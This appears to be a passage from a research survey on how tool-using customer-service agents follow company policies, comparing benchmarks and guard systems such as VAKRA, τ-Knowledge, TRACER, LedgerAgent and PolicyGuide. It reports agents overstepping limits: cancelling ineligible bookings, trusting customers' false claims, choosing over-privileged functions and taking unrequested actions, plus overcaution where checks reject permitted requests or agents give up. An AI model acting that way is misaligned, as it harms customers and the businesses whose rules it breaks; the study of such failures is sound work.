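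Software can do part of the translation. Yu and colleagues' compiler produces 830 programs in about a tenth of a second, but it starts from rules that are already machine-readable, and they didn't test it on ordinary prose. Xiao and colleagues use a language model to draft rules from policy documents. Their system then translates each rule back into plain language so a person can check it.

Real procedures may also be harder to follow than the ones in these tests. *SOP-Maze* uses 23 procedures from actual businesses, some with many options at one step and others with long chains of conditions. Nearly all leading models struggle with it.

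Even a carefully written graph won't cover everything customers ask for. Suppose the agent has opened the reservation and the customer says she would rather fly a day later than cancel. The airline graph above offers only a cancellation or a refusal, so neither function is right, and coverage in the earlier formula is zero. Judging by Liu and colleagues' results, the agent might well cancel anyway. The graph's author could add a transfer to a human agent under every node, although Lee's tests suggest that models don't reliably choose that kind of option.

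Yu and colleagues decided not to block calls because customers change their minds, and an agent can often gather the same evidence in several valid orders, not all of which the procedure's author will have foreseen. They still recommend hard checks for actions that can't be undone. An airline, for example, could let the agent look things up in any order and enforce the procedure only for cancellations and refunds.

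Someone also has to update the graph when the policy changes. If the airline extends its 24-hour cancellation period to 48 hours and nobody edits the condition, a program that enforces the graph will refuse cancellations on the second day, even if the model would have applied the new rule correctly.

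## Finding functions under written policies: VAKRA, τ-Knowledge and TRACER

SOP-Agent works only after someone has turned the rules into a graph. Many companies instead have many documents and a long list of functions, and the agent has to find what it needs during the conversation. Three works test agents in this situation. *VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) asks agents questions and forbids certain sources of information. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) hides a bank's rules and most of its functions in about 700 documents. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) shortlists functions by comparing the task so far with earlier successful runs.

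| Work | What is retrieved | What the model can call | How rule violations count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naik and colleagues | Documents | Every function for the subject area | Using a forbidden source fails the question |
| Shi and colleagues | Documents containing rules and function names | 14 basic functions, plus any it finds in the documents | Only if they change the final database |
| Kher and colleagues | Functions | Only the shortlist | No separate score |

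### VAKRA: rules about which sources to use

Naik and colleagues at IBM turned databases on 62 subjects, from airlines to ice hockey, into more than 8,000 functions that look up facts. The agent sees every function for the question's subject, 116 on average and up to 328. For the hardest questions, it can also search about 20,000 documents on the subject. Many questions need several calls, with the result of one used as an argument in the next.

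A policy in VAKRA is a sentence that restricts the agent's sources, for example by forbidding it to use documents for questions about movies. If only the documents contain the answer, the agent should reply that it has no suitable function. Each call has a label for its type of source, so a program can check compliance from the record of calls. An agent that consults a forbidden source fails even if its answer is correct. An agent that follows the policy must also retrieve the right information and answer correctly to pass. A language model judges this where a simple comparison isn't enough.

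The table shows the percentage of questions that five of the eleven models got right in this hardest setting.

| Model | No policy | Policy doesn't affect the answer | Policy makes the question unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 40.7 | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.8 | 25.9 | 2.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 16.1 | 24.7 | 7.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.8 | 24.7 | 17.1 |

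The benchmark has 244 questions with policies, and the percentages fit a split of 162 that remain answerable and 82 that don't. On that split, GPT-5.5 handled only about 4 of the 82 correctly. All eleven models scored higher on questions whose policy didn't affect the answer than on questions with no policy. The two groups contain different questions, so the policies didn't necessarily help. Measuring the effect of a policy would require asking the same questions with and without it.

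Naik and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.7 doesn't recognize when a policy rules out an answer, so it gives one anyway. Their score doesn't distinguish an agent that searched the forbidden documents from one that obeyed the policy but guessed. A company would care about this difference, because only the first agent broke the rule.

A restricted list could enforce this kind of policy directly, because the policy is about which functions the agent may call. Once a program recognizes that a question is about movies, it can remove the document search from the list. The agent might still make up an answer, but it couldn't consult the documents. As with forbidden cancellations, ranking functions by relevance wouldn't be enough. VAKRA's software can shortlist functions by their similarity to the question, but Naik and colleagues report no results with this option.

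### Fewer functions, more mistakes in the arguments

VAKRA also offers similar data through three sets of functions. The first has nine general functions, such as filtering and aggregating, that take many arguments. The second has 26 narrower versions of these, which need fewer arguments. The third has functions that each answer one kind of question in a single call. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 got each part right, counting only questions where it had got the earlier parts right.

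| | 9 general functions | 26 specific functions | About 116 single-purpose functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls needed per question | 3.9 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Right functions (%) | 86.6 | 60.7 | 92.8 |
| Right arguments too (%) | 64.1 | 58.8 | 81.8 |
| Right final answer too (%) | 50.0 | 51.0 | 70.4 |

GPT-5.5 chose the right functions much more often with nine available than with 26, but it made so many mistakes in the arguments that its score was about the same. The two sets of questions aren't identical, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that merging many functions into a few general ones isn't enough to make an agent reliable, because merging moves part of the choice into the arguments.

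Even when the agent made the right calls, it often answered wrongly. When GPT-5.5 failed this way with the single-purpose functions, it had added unsupported information in 62% of cases and misread or cut off the function's result in the other 38%. Combining sources was harder still. In 58 questions, the agent had to find a name or other detail in a document and pass it to a function, and the best model at this, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded in 19.

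### τ-Knowledge: rules and functions in the same documents

VAKRA's agents only look up information. In τ-Knowledge, agents serve customers of a fictional bank and can open accounts, cancel cards and pay bills. The bank's 698 documents total about 195,000 tokens and describe its products, internal procedures and 51 functions that the agent can't see at first. Each task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 function calls on average.

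To use a hidden function, the agent has to find its name in a document, unlock it by that exact name and then call it. Names such as `update_transaction_rewards_3847` end in arbitrary digits, so the agent can hardly guess them. The document that names a function often also explains when to use it, so the agent sees the rule when it needs it. But the agent can unlock a function with the name alone, without showing that the customer qualifies.

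In one task, a customer wants to close her credit card because the annual fee is too high. The procedure tells the agent to:

1. Check for open disputes, replacement cards on order and an unpaid balance. The agent finds that she owes $75 and, with her agreement, pays it from her checking account.
2. Check whether the bank has already tried to keep her as a card customer in the past year.
3. Ask why she wants to close the card and record the reason.
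4. Offer to waive the fee for a year, because she has had the card for at least two years.

She accepts, so the agent should apply the waiver and leave the card open. A retriever that uses only her first message would tend to return functions for closing cards, but the correct final call applies a waiver she didn't know she could ask for.

Shi and colleagues grade a task by comparing the final database with the correct one, as in the original τ-bench. Some required steps, including checking identity and logging the reason for closing the card, leave a record in the database, so an agent that skips them fails. The grade doesn't distinguish failures caused by breaking a rule from ordinary mistakes, such as recommending the wrong account.

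### Results by model and search method

The agents searched the documents in one of three main ways. Two used a search function that returned ten documents, ranked either by embeddings or by BM25. The third gave the agent a command line, where it could search and open the documents as files. In a fourth condition, the agent received exactly the documents the task required. The table gives the percentage of the 97 tasks completed per attempt. The embedding results are for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the two embedding models tested.

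| Model | Embeddings | BM25 | Command line | Needed documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 24.7 | 24.5 | 25.5 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 12.4 | 9.5 | 11.6 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.6 | 17.8 | 24.7 | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8 | 16.8 | 22.4 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.9 | 13.7 | 15.7 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.6 | 18.6 | 20.6 | 36.3 |

The choice of model mattered more than the choice between embeddings and BM25. The command line worked best on average, but only the models that reasoned benefited from it. Without access to the documents, the agents completed about 1% to 2% of the tasks.

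Finding more of the needed documents didn't always lead to more completed tasks. With the command line, Opus 4.5 found 62% of them and GPT-5.2 with high reasoning found 46%, but the two models completed about the same share of tasks.

Shi and colleagues also tested the document equivalent of a full-list baseline by putting all 698 documents into the prompt. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning then completed only 11.9% of the tasks, about half as many as when it searched, and Gemini 3 Flash fell to 8.8%. The models presumably did worse than with an incomplete search because the irrelevant documents distracted them. This is good evidence for selecting what the model reads, but weaker evidence for shortlisting functions, because the agents that searched could search again if they missed a document.

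### When the agent already has the right documents

Even with exactly the right documents, the best model failed 60% of the time, and it completed only 26.8% of the tasks in all four attempts. Some of the difficulty comes from how the rules interact. In one task, a customer asks the agent to close his savings account, open a business account, close his checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. But the bank won't open a business account for anyone who has a closed account. A new savings account requires an existing account at least 14 days old, and closing the old checking account would leave him with only a 12-day-old one, so the agent has to open both new accounts before it closes anything.

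A list of functions whose preconditions hold wouldn't prevent this mistake. The bank allows the customer to close his accounts, and closing them is a problem only because of what he wants next. The program would have to plan for all four requests together.

Agents also believed customers too readily. In another task, a customer says that the bank has approved all her disputes and asks for the money, but the bank's system shows that one disputed payment is still under review. Many agents credited her account without checking. A program could help here by withholding the function that credits accounts until the bank has approved the dispute.

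Shi and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures from all their tests. About 23% involved inefficient searches or unjustified assumptions, 14.5% involved misunderstanding how the bank's products interact, 5% were mistakes in the order of steps, and 4% came from trusting the customer. The last three kinds can happen even when the agent has every document it needs.

Newer models do better. A later update, Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* (2026), reports that GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of tasks per attempt and 20.6% in all four attempts when it could choose how to search. It searched about half as often as GPT-5.2, but more precisely. Strong agents also searched again when the customer brought up something new. Weaker ones often did what the customer wanted and then did something nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute after ordering a replacement card.

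AutomationBench-AA, a newer test, has a more useful score for measuring violations. Agents have to find the functions they need in simulated business software, and they earn partial credit for each objective, but a single rule violation reduces the task's score to zero. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, replaced the banking tasks in its overall index with this test in September 2026.

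### TRACER: a shortlist from earlier runs

The agents in τ-Knowledge decide for themselves what to look for. With TRACER, a program prepares a new shortlist before each call, and the model can choose only from that list. Kher and colleagues at Microsoft build on an idea that Patel and colleagues also used, that an agent's past calls help predict its next one.

TRACER stores successful past runs in a prefix tree, the structure that constrained decoding uses for function names. Here each branch adds a function call instead of a token. The program finds the place in the tree that matches the calls the agent has made since the customer's last message, and the functions that came next in earlier runs become the candidates. It then scores each candidate $t$:

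$$s(t) = \frac{1}{T}\Big[(1-w)\,L(t) + w\,P(t)\Big].$$

$P(t)$ is the logarithm of how often $t$ came next at this point in earlier runs. For $L(t)$, the program measures how similar the current conversation is to those in which each candidate came next, then takes the logarithm of $t$'s share of the total. A small trained model sets the weight $w$ and the scale $T$ at each step. $T$ doesn't affect the ranking, only the confidence assigned to it.

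Suppose an airline agent has just opened a reservation. In earlier runs, cancelling came next 60% of the time and changing the flights 40%, but this customer has talked about flying a day later, so the similarity shares are 0.3 for cancelling and 0.7 for changing. With $T = 1$ and $w = 0.02$, about its average in the main tests, cancelling scores $0.98 \ln 0.3 + 0.02 \ln 0.6 \approx -1.19$ and changing scores $0.98 \ln 0.7 + 0.02 \ln 0.4 \approx -0.37$, so changing the flights ranks first.

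If the sequence of calls isn't in the tree, or no candidate stands out enough, the program ranks all functions by how similar their descriptions are to the conversation.

### Better choices, but not more completed tasks

The main test combines τ²-bench's retail and telecom domains. Kher and colleagues took successful runs from public leaderboards, then added invented functions and conversations, bringing the total to 128 functions, many of them easy to confuse. In the first version of the test, the agent chose one function at a time, and the program continued with the correct call even when the agent chose wrongly. In the second, the program continued with the agent's choice, right or wrong. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

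| Functions shown (K) | Right function, TRACER (%) | Right function, ranked by description (%) | Requests completed, TRACER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.9 | 27.7 | 55.3 |
| 10 | 59.0 | 34.4 | 56.2 |
| 20 | 58.7 | 43.1 | 57.6 |
| 30 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 58.3 |

When given all 128 functions, GPT-5.4 chose the right one about 57% of the time and completed 58.2% of the requests. A TRACER shortlist of five was better for single choices but slightly worse for whole requests, and even a shortlist of 30 only matched the full list. TRACER helped the weaker GPT-5.4-mini more, raising the share of requests it completed from about 39% with the full list to 53% to 54%.

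Kher and colleagues report coverage only for K = 5, in a separate test of how to set $w$, where the five functions included the right one 98.4% of the time. That test probably left out steps where the sequence of calls wasn't in the tree. Such steps made up about 13% of the main test, and with ten functions the agent chose correctly in only about a sixth of them. Still, GPT-5.4 chose better from five functions than from ten, although coverage can't have been lower with ten. The extra functions evidently caused more wrong choices than they prevented.

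When the agent had to continue from its own choices, the share of steps outside the tree rose to about 37%. A single unusual call could take it into a sequence that no earlier run contained, where the program had to rank by description, which works much less well. Kher and colleagues suggest showing the full list at those steps, but they haven't tested this with an agent that continues from its own choices.

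### What TRACER says about following rules

TRACER measures function choice and task success, but not compliance. Its test of success also leaves out much of what makes a policy hard to follow. Kher and colleagues rewrote the retail policy so that it wouldn't contradict any of the recorded or invented runs. Under the new version, the agent doesn't have to check an order's status before choosing a function, though many real policies require such checks. They also kept only turns with at least one function call, so the test has no turn where the agent should just refuse or ask a question. And the grader ends each run once the request is complete, before the agent can add an unwanted action like the fraud dispute in Sierra's example.

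One reported gain is hard to interpret for the same reason. With the full list, GPT-5.4 often called `get_order_details` when the recorded run directly called a more specific function, such as the one for splitting a shipment. TRACER reduced these lookups from 36.4% to 16.4% of the relevant steps. Some of these lookups may have been needless, and others sensible precautions.

In another case, the shortlist did prevent a harmful call. A customer asked for a prepaid return label, and the agent with the full list tried to start a return instead. TRACER ranked the function for starting a return ninth, so it wasn't on the five-function shortlist, and the agent with the shortlist called the function for the label.

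The banking tasks give the most direct evidence about required steps, although Kher and colleagues tested them only one choice at a time. They also listed all 103 functions and unlocking steps, so the agent didn't have to find their names in the documents. The table compares GPT-5.4's choices from the full list with its choices from a shorter list, made by a version of TRACER that always adds three widely used functions to the ten it retrieves.

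| Type of call | Steps | Right choice, full list (%) | Right choice, shortlist (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a function | 228 | 14.8 | 24.6 |
| Searching the bank's documents | 594 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| Verification | 73 | 94.1 | 72.1 |
| Reading customer data | 293 | 72.1 | 38.6 |
| Changing data | 230 | 86.7 | 73.0 |

The shortlist made the agent more likely to unlock a function before using it, because every successful run had done so. But the agent also missed more verification steps and more lookups of customer data, which a policy often requires before the agent changes anything. Some of these misses may only be differences in order, since in most cases the test accepts only the recorded next call. Across all types of calls, the agent did slightly worse with the shortlist (52.5%) than with the full list (54.8%).

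### The comparison nobody has run

None of the three works counts rule violations for the same agent, tasks and policy, both with a free choice of functions and with a retrieved shortlist. Kher and colleagues come closest, but they changed the policy and scored only success. Shi and colleagues kept the policy the same but varied the document search, not the list of functions. Naik and colleagues use a program to check compliance and have software for making a shortlist, but they didn't test the two together.

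The banking tasks would suit such an experiment. One agent would see all the functions, another a retrieved shortlist, and a third a list of the same length that always includes the needed function and the checks that go with it. The third agent's results would show how much of any difference comes from functions the retriever missed. All three would need the original policy and the option to call nothing, and would have to decide for themselves when to stop. The score would have to count forbidden changes, skipped checks and wrongful refusals separately.

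## The right function and a broken rule: customer-service agents

The function that best matches a request can still be one that the policy rules out, as the gpt-4o-mini agent's forbidden cancellation showed. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar τ²-bench case, in which the customer says she won't accept "no". The agent opened her reservation, which showed that she didn't qualify to cancel, and then tried to cancel it anyway.

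### Five causes of violations

Violations result from different problems before the function call, so different measures could have prevented them. The table illustrates five causes, using a cancellation as the example.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Forbidden action | The record shows that the customer doesn't qualify, and the agent cancels anyway |
| Skipped check | The agent cancels without looking up her insurance |
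| Wrong argument | She qualifies, but the agent sends the refund to the wrong card |
| Stale fact | The agent relies on a status that one of its own calls has since changed |
| Hidden fact | The booking is part of a fraud investigation, and nothing the agent can see shows this |

An agent can break a rule it has just stated correctly. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, reports a run in which Mistral-Large-3 concluded that a reservation was ineligible for cancellation and then cancelled it. In another task, a customer falsely claimed to be a gold member. The same model accepted her claim in two of four runs and offered compensation, although it could have looked up her membership.

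An agent that skips a required check often still reaches the correct outcome. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) audited τ²-bench's telecom tasks, in which the agent helps customers with phone problems. An ordinary ReAct agent built on GPT-5.4 took every required step in the right order in only 35.4% of the cases where it reached the correct outcome.

Uddin and colleagues give an example in which the agent chose the correct function but entered a wrong argument. A customer wanted to return a tablet and have $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. The agent entered that card, but the shop refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, and the customer had paid with a gift card.

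*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that relied on an outdated order status. A customer wanted to return a water bottle and exchange two other items from the same order. The agent saw that the order's status was "delivered" and promised both. The return changed that status, so the exchange function then produced an error. The function prevented a rule violation, but the agent couldn't keep its promise to exchange the items.

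*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studied hidden facts with workplace assistants rather than customer-service agents. In one case, a user asks the assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. Only HR and management may read one of the files, but neither its name nor its description shows this. Five models broke a rule in 90% to 98% of 60 such cases. The models' instructions told them to work fast and not ask unnecessary questions, which may have raised these rates.

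Adding general rules to the prompt lowered the overall violation rate from 95.3% to 40.7%, even though the models still couldn't see the decisive facts. They were presumably guessing from names and context which requests were risky. Wu and Gong's figures for harmless requests count violations, not refusals, so they don't show whether this caution also led the models to refuse harmless requests.

A program that could read the hidden records did much better. It caught 267 of the 304 violations in the original runs and wrongly flagged only 5 of 295 harmless cases. This result is close to a best case, because the records were complete and Wu and Gong wrote the program's rules for the same kinds of violation they tested.

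### Airline rules and retail rules

Even a careful reader sometimes can't tell what a policy requires. Cao checked every clause of τ²-bench's airline and retail policies for gaps and contradictions, then analysed 1,968 runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. The airline policy had 15 of these loopholes, which affected seven of its 50 tasks, and the retail policy had two, which affected none of its 114 tasks.

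One loophole is that customers can't change the flights on a basic economy ticket but can change its cabin. An agent could upgrade a customer to economy and then change her flights. The policy doesn't specify whether the flight restriction still applies after the upgrade.

A list of currently permitted functions wouldn't resolve this. If the program that makes the list reads the cabin from the booking record, it will offer the flight change as soon as the upgrade has gone through. The programmer will then have decided for the airline that customers can change flights after upgrading, perhaps without noticing.

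When Sierra revised the benchmark, it edited the tasks and left the policy unchanged. In one task, the customer now asks for the upgrade and then the flight change, and the agent should do both. In another, the customer refuses any upgrade, and the agent should change nothing. Cao recommends instead adding one sentence to the policy, telling agents not to propose this route unless the customer asks for it. That would give the right result in both tasks and cover future ones.

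Another clause lets the agent offer a certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". GPT-5 treated this as requiring the customer to change or cancel first. In one run, it changed the flights and then issued a $150 certificate. The run failed because the answer key included the same certificate but no flight change.

GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of its attempts at the seven affected tasks and 64.5% of its attempts at the others. For the other two models, the gap was about 5 percentage points. Cao argues that this pattern suggests the tasks were ambiguous rather than merely difficult, because difficulty should affect the strongest model least. The evidence is weak, since each model made only 28 attempts at these tasks, and several of Kimi's ended after repeated function errors.

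The retail policy has gaps too, but checks in the functions fill them. For example, the agent may modify an order only once, and the policy has no rule on whether a failed attempt counts. A modification changes the order's status, and the functions then reject further modifications. Cao counted 32 checks like this in the retail functions and 18 in the airline functions.

The airline policy is also more complicated, with 24 "if" clauses compared with 13 in the retail policy. The comparison therefore can't show whether stricter functions or simpler rules protect the retail tasks. Stricter functions and simpler rules also tend to occur together, because simple rules are easier to build into functions.

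### Reminding the agent of the rules

If the functions don't enforce a rule, a developer can at least show it to the agent when it applies. Mishra and colleagues built IRMA, a system that adds three things to the customer's latest message: her earlier messages, a short list of rules that apply, and a few suggested functions, each with a one-line explanation. Separate language models write the list of rules and the list of functions. The agent's prompt includes an instruction to choose only from the suggested functions, but no program enforces this.

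Mishra and colleagues tested the parts separately on the 50 airline tasks, using GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed per attempt and the percentage completed in all five attempts.

| Added to the customer's message | Per attempt | All five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested functions | 42.4 | 10 |
| Rules | 41.6 | 14 |
| Earlier messages | 41.6 | 16 |
| Earlier messages and functions | 44.8 | 12 |
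| Rules and functions | 38.0 | 16 |
| Earlier messages and rules | 42.8 | 22 |
| All three | 45.2 | 30 |

The last two rows differ only in the suggested functions, which raised the share of tasks completed in all five attempts from 22% to 30%, a difference of four tasks. Adding the same suggestions to the earlier messages alone lowered the share from 16% to 12%, so the benefit is uncertain and may depend on also having the rules. The test doesn't measure the effect of restricting the list, because the agent could still call every function.

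The agent's instructions mattered about as much. IRMA normally tells the agent to ask follow-up questions before it acts. Replacing those instructions with a standard ReAct prompt lowered the share of tasks completed in all five attempts from 30% to 22%. In retail, the complete system did slightly worse than ordinary function calling on single attempts (58.3% against 60.5%) but better when tasks had to be completed in all five (37.4% against 26.1%).

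A system like IRMA has to find the rules that apply. Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*, tested how much it matters if a retriever finds the wrong rule. They trained small Qwen2.5 models to classify an airline agent's next action as one to allow, verify further or refuse. Each model reads the request, the facts found so far, the type of action and one rule.

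The retriever searched 122 statements from the benchmark and ranked the governing rule first in only 7% of 85 cases. Yet the 3-billion-parameter classifier had a macro-F1 score of 0.58 with the retrieved statement, almost as high as the 0.60 it reached with the correct rule. It scored 0.32 with a random statement and 0.21 with no statement. Macro-F1 weights the three decisions equally, and a perfect classifier would score 1.

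The 85 cases come from only 15 tasks, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.23 to a gain of 0.21 when the retrieved statement replaces the correct rule. It is also unclear why the retrieved statements helped. Of the 79 that weren't the governing rule, 59 didn't apply to the case, but they resembled the customer's situation and may have helped by giving the classifier more context. A classifier that does well with an inapplicable rule is evidently not just applying the rule, so this result is only weak evidence that it could enforce a new policy.

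### Choosing rules and checking them

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents gain from seeing only the relevant rules and, separately, how much they gain from having a program check those rules. The system learns rules from a user's corrections, such as a request to delete temporary files before finishing. These rules are personal preferences rather than company policies, and the tests didn't involve customer service.

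For each task, TellOnce selects the rules that apply and shows them to the agent. It then checks the agent's actions and replies, using code for simple rules and a language model for those that need interpretation. When it finds a violation, it can block the action or prompt the agent for a revision.

The table shows the percentage of the agent's turns or answers that violated at least one preference. ClawArena is a set of tasks in which the available information changes over time, and the MemoryArena tasks involve travel planning.

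| Test and model | All rules shown | Relevant rules shown | Relevant rules and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.7 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.3 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 16.8 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.9 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

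Selecting the relevant rules, which resembles shortlisting functions, lowered violations by 1.0 to 4.8 points. Checking and intervening lowered them by another 15.1 to 16.3 points on ClawArena, but only 0.7 to 2.7 on MemoryArena, where the agents already followed most rules once they saw them. In a smaller test on coding tasks, selection didn't help. Six models followed 55.0% of the applicable preferences when they saw every rule, 54.0% when they saw only the relevant ones, and 70.1% with checks.

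### Keeping a record and checking each change

LedgerAgent, the system Uddin and colleagues built, keeps a record of the facts the agent looks up. A program stores each result in a fixed place, such as the entry for a particular reservation. The model sees the whole record before each reply, so it doesn't have to search a long conversation for a fare or an order's status.

Before the agent changes anything, coded checks compare the call with the record. The program then runs the call, sends it back to the model with the reason it broke a rule, or refuses the action. This requires no extra language-model queries. In the cancellation case, the program blocked the call because none of the policy's conditions held. In the tablet case, it sent the call back because the refund had to go to the gift card. The customer agreed, and the agent submitted the return again.

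Only lookups update the record, so after a change the record is stale until the agent looks again. It also can't include anything that the functions don't return.

Uddin and colleagues compared LedgerAgent with ordinary function calling on the same models. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed per attempt, without and with LedgerAgent.

| Domain | Coded checks | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 | MiniMax M2.5 |
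|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 10 | 69.0 → 74.0 | 66.5 → 76.0 | 61.5 → 63.0 |
| Retail | 12 | 57.5 → 70.6 | 61.0 → 67.1 | 33.6 → 58.1 |
| Telecom | 6 | 90.8 → 76.5 | 80.3 → 75.9 | 81.8 → 74.8 |
| Telehealth | 0 | 15.0 → 25.0 | 20.0 → 27.5 | 18.8 → 28.8 |

These results combine the effects of the record and the checks, except in telehealth, which had no checks. Any real improvement there must come from the record alone, though telehealth has only 20 tasks. The record may also explain much of the gain in retail, since the shop's own functions already enforce many rules.

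In telecom, all three models completed fewer tasks per attempt, but two of them completed a larger share of tasks in all four attempts. For GLM-5, that share rose from 50.9% to 62.3%. In nearly all the remaining failures, the model missed an action, such as a required transfer to another department or person.

The ten airline checks also did not prevent every violation. In several failures, the agent gave in to an insistent customer and made a flight change or cabin downgrade that the policy forbids.

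### Guiding the whole procedure

A check that runs just before a change to the company's database comes too late for steps the agent should have taken earlier. In the telecom tasks, the agent has to diagnose the fault, tell the customer what to do on her phone and verify that it worked. Many of these steps change nothing in the database, so they never trigger a check like LedgerAgent's.

PolicyGuide, by Kang and colleagues, tracks the procedure from the start. A language model turns the policy into a graph of steps beforehand. Each time the customer writes, a second model determines how far each of her requests has progressed through the graph and gives the agent the next step. It takes facts about eligibility only from function results, and the customer's choices and consent from her messages.

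Unlike SOP-Agent, PolicyGuide leaves every function available. If the agent attempts a change too early, the program removes the call and sends the agent new guidance. It does this only once per customer message, so if the agent ignores the guidance and repeats the call, the call goes through.

Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuide with two systems that check only individual calls. ToolGuard checks them with code. PolicyGuard, an earlier system of theirs, has a language model read the conversation and check every proposed change. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed per attempt with GPT-5.4, separately for tasks where the agent must prevent a forbidden change and tasks where it must make a permitted one.

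| System | Airline, forbidden | Airline, permitted | Telecom, forbidden | Telecom, permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 43.3 | 72.1 | 18.0 |
| ToolGuard | 96.9 | 21.2 | not tested | not tested |
| PolicyGuard | 100.0 | 44.2 | 73.3 | 20.8 |
| PolicyGuide | 97.9 | 58.7 | 89.5 | 84.9 |

PolicyGuard prevented every forbidden airline change but hardly helped with permitted ones. PolicyGuide helped with both, and its largest gain was in telecom, where the order of steps matters most. In retail it raised the overall score only from 80.0% to 80.9%, which could be chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, PolicyGuide and PolicyGuard both raised the share of airline tasks completed in all four attempts from 72% to 78%.

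PolicyGuide also led to fewer skipped steps. In the telecom audit, agents using PolicyGuide completed every required step in order and reached the correct outcome in 56.2% of attempts, compared with 17.5% without guidance and 13.1% with PolicyGuard. Two of PolicyGuide's developers wrote the list of required steps from the original policy, at first working independently.

The graph and the second model both seem necessary. With neither, the agent completed 25.0% of 40 telecom tasks in all four attempts. Putting the graph in the agent's own prompt raised this to 32.5%, and giving the second model the original policy text instead of the graph raised it to 35.0%. Combining the graph and the second model raised it to 67.5%. In retail, an agent that had to follow the graph by itself scored 35.0%, compared with 57.5% for an agent without the graph.

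Kang and colleagues also used simulated customers who lied about their eligibility to get a forbidden change. On 20 airline tasks, these customers succeeded in 20.0% of attempts without a guard, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide.

### When every function on the list would do

An agent can complete a task correctly and still use a function with more privilege than the task needs. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They used 544 scenarios from an existing benchmark, each with six functions that can all do the job.

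In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. Three of the six available functions do this through the normal HR process, which validates and logs the change. The other three have broader powers, such as writing directly to the employee database without validation. Any of the six would score as correct on selection accuracy.

The first call to each ordinary function fails with a temporary error, and a second call works. Parkinson and colleagues tested whether it helped to label each function with its privileges, such as "administer, cost 9/10". In another condition, they also told the agent to use the least powerful function and to retry at the same level after an error. The table gives percentages of scenarios for five of the eight models. "Too early" means the agent used a high-privilege function before trying all three ordinary ones, and "safe" means it completed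 the task without using any high-privilege function.

| Model | Too early, no labels | Too early, labels | Too early, labels and instruction | Safe, no labels | Safe, labels | Safe, labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 30.7 |
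| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 20.0 |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful functions. Agents tried all three ordinary functions, got an error from each and then used a powerful one, although a retry would have worked. DeepSeek even used powerful functions in more scenarios with labels (71.3%) than without (62.9%). Labels in the same format that gave response times instead of privileges didn't reduce early use of powerful functions in any model, so the information about privileges seems to matter.

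Errors caused most of the problem, at least in two smaller Qwen3 models. When every function worked the first time, these models used a powerful function in only 6% to 8% of scenarios. Sonnet 4.6 seldom used one even after errors, but it completed only about a fifth of the tasks because it usually stopped and reported the failure instead of retrying.

A program could keep an agent from using powerful functions unnecessarily by leaving them off the list. To do so safely, it would have to determine that an ordinary function is enough, and in a real system some errors cannot be undone.

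### The costs of checking

The most direct drawback of a check is that it may reject something the customer is entitled to. With ToolGuard, the share of permitted airline changes that the agent completed fell from 43.3% to 21.2%. The share it completed in all four attempts stayed at 19.2%, so the losses were in tasks it had previously completed only some of the time. Coded checks don't have to cause such losses, since the program by Xiao and colleagues blocked nearly all forbidden requests on SOPBench with almost no loss of permitted ones.

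Agents may also give up too easily. In 70.3% of LedgerAgent's remaining failures, the agent left out a required action. Often it had transferred the customer to a person after a problem with a payment method, even though the policy allowed another solution. It is unclear how many of these transfers the checks caused. Kang and colleagues attribute ten of 18 failed telecom attempts with PolicyGuide to the second model handing the customer over too early.

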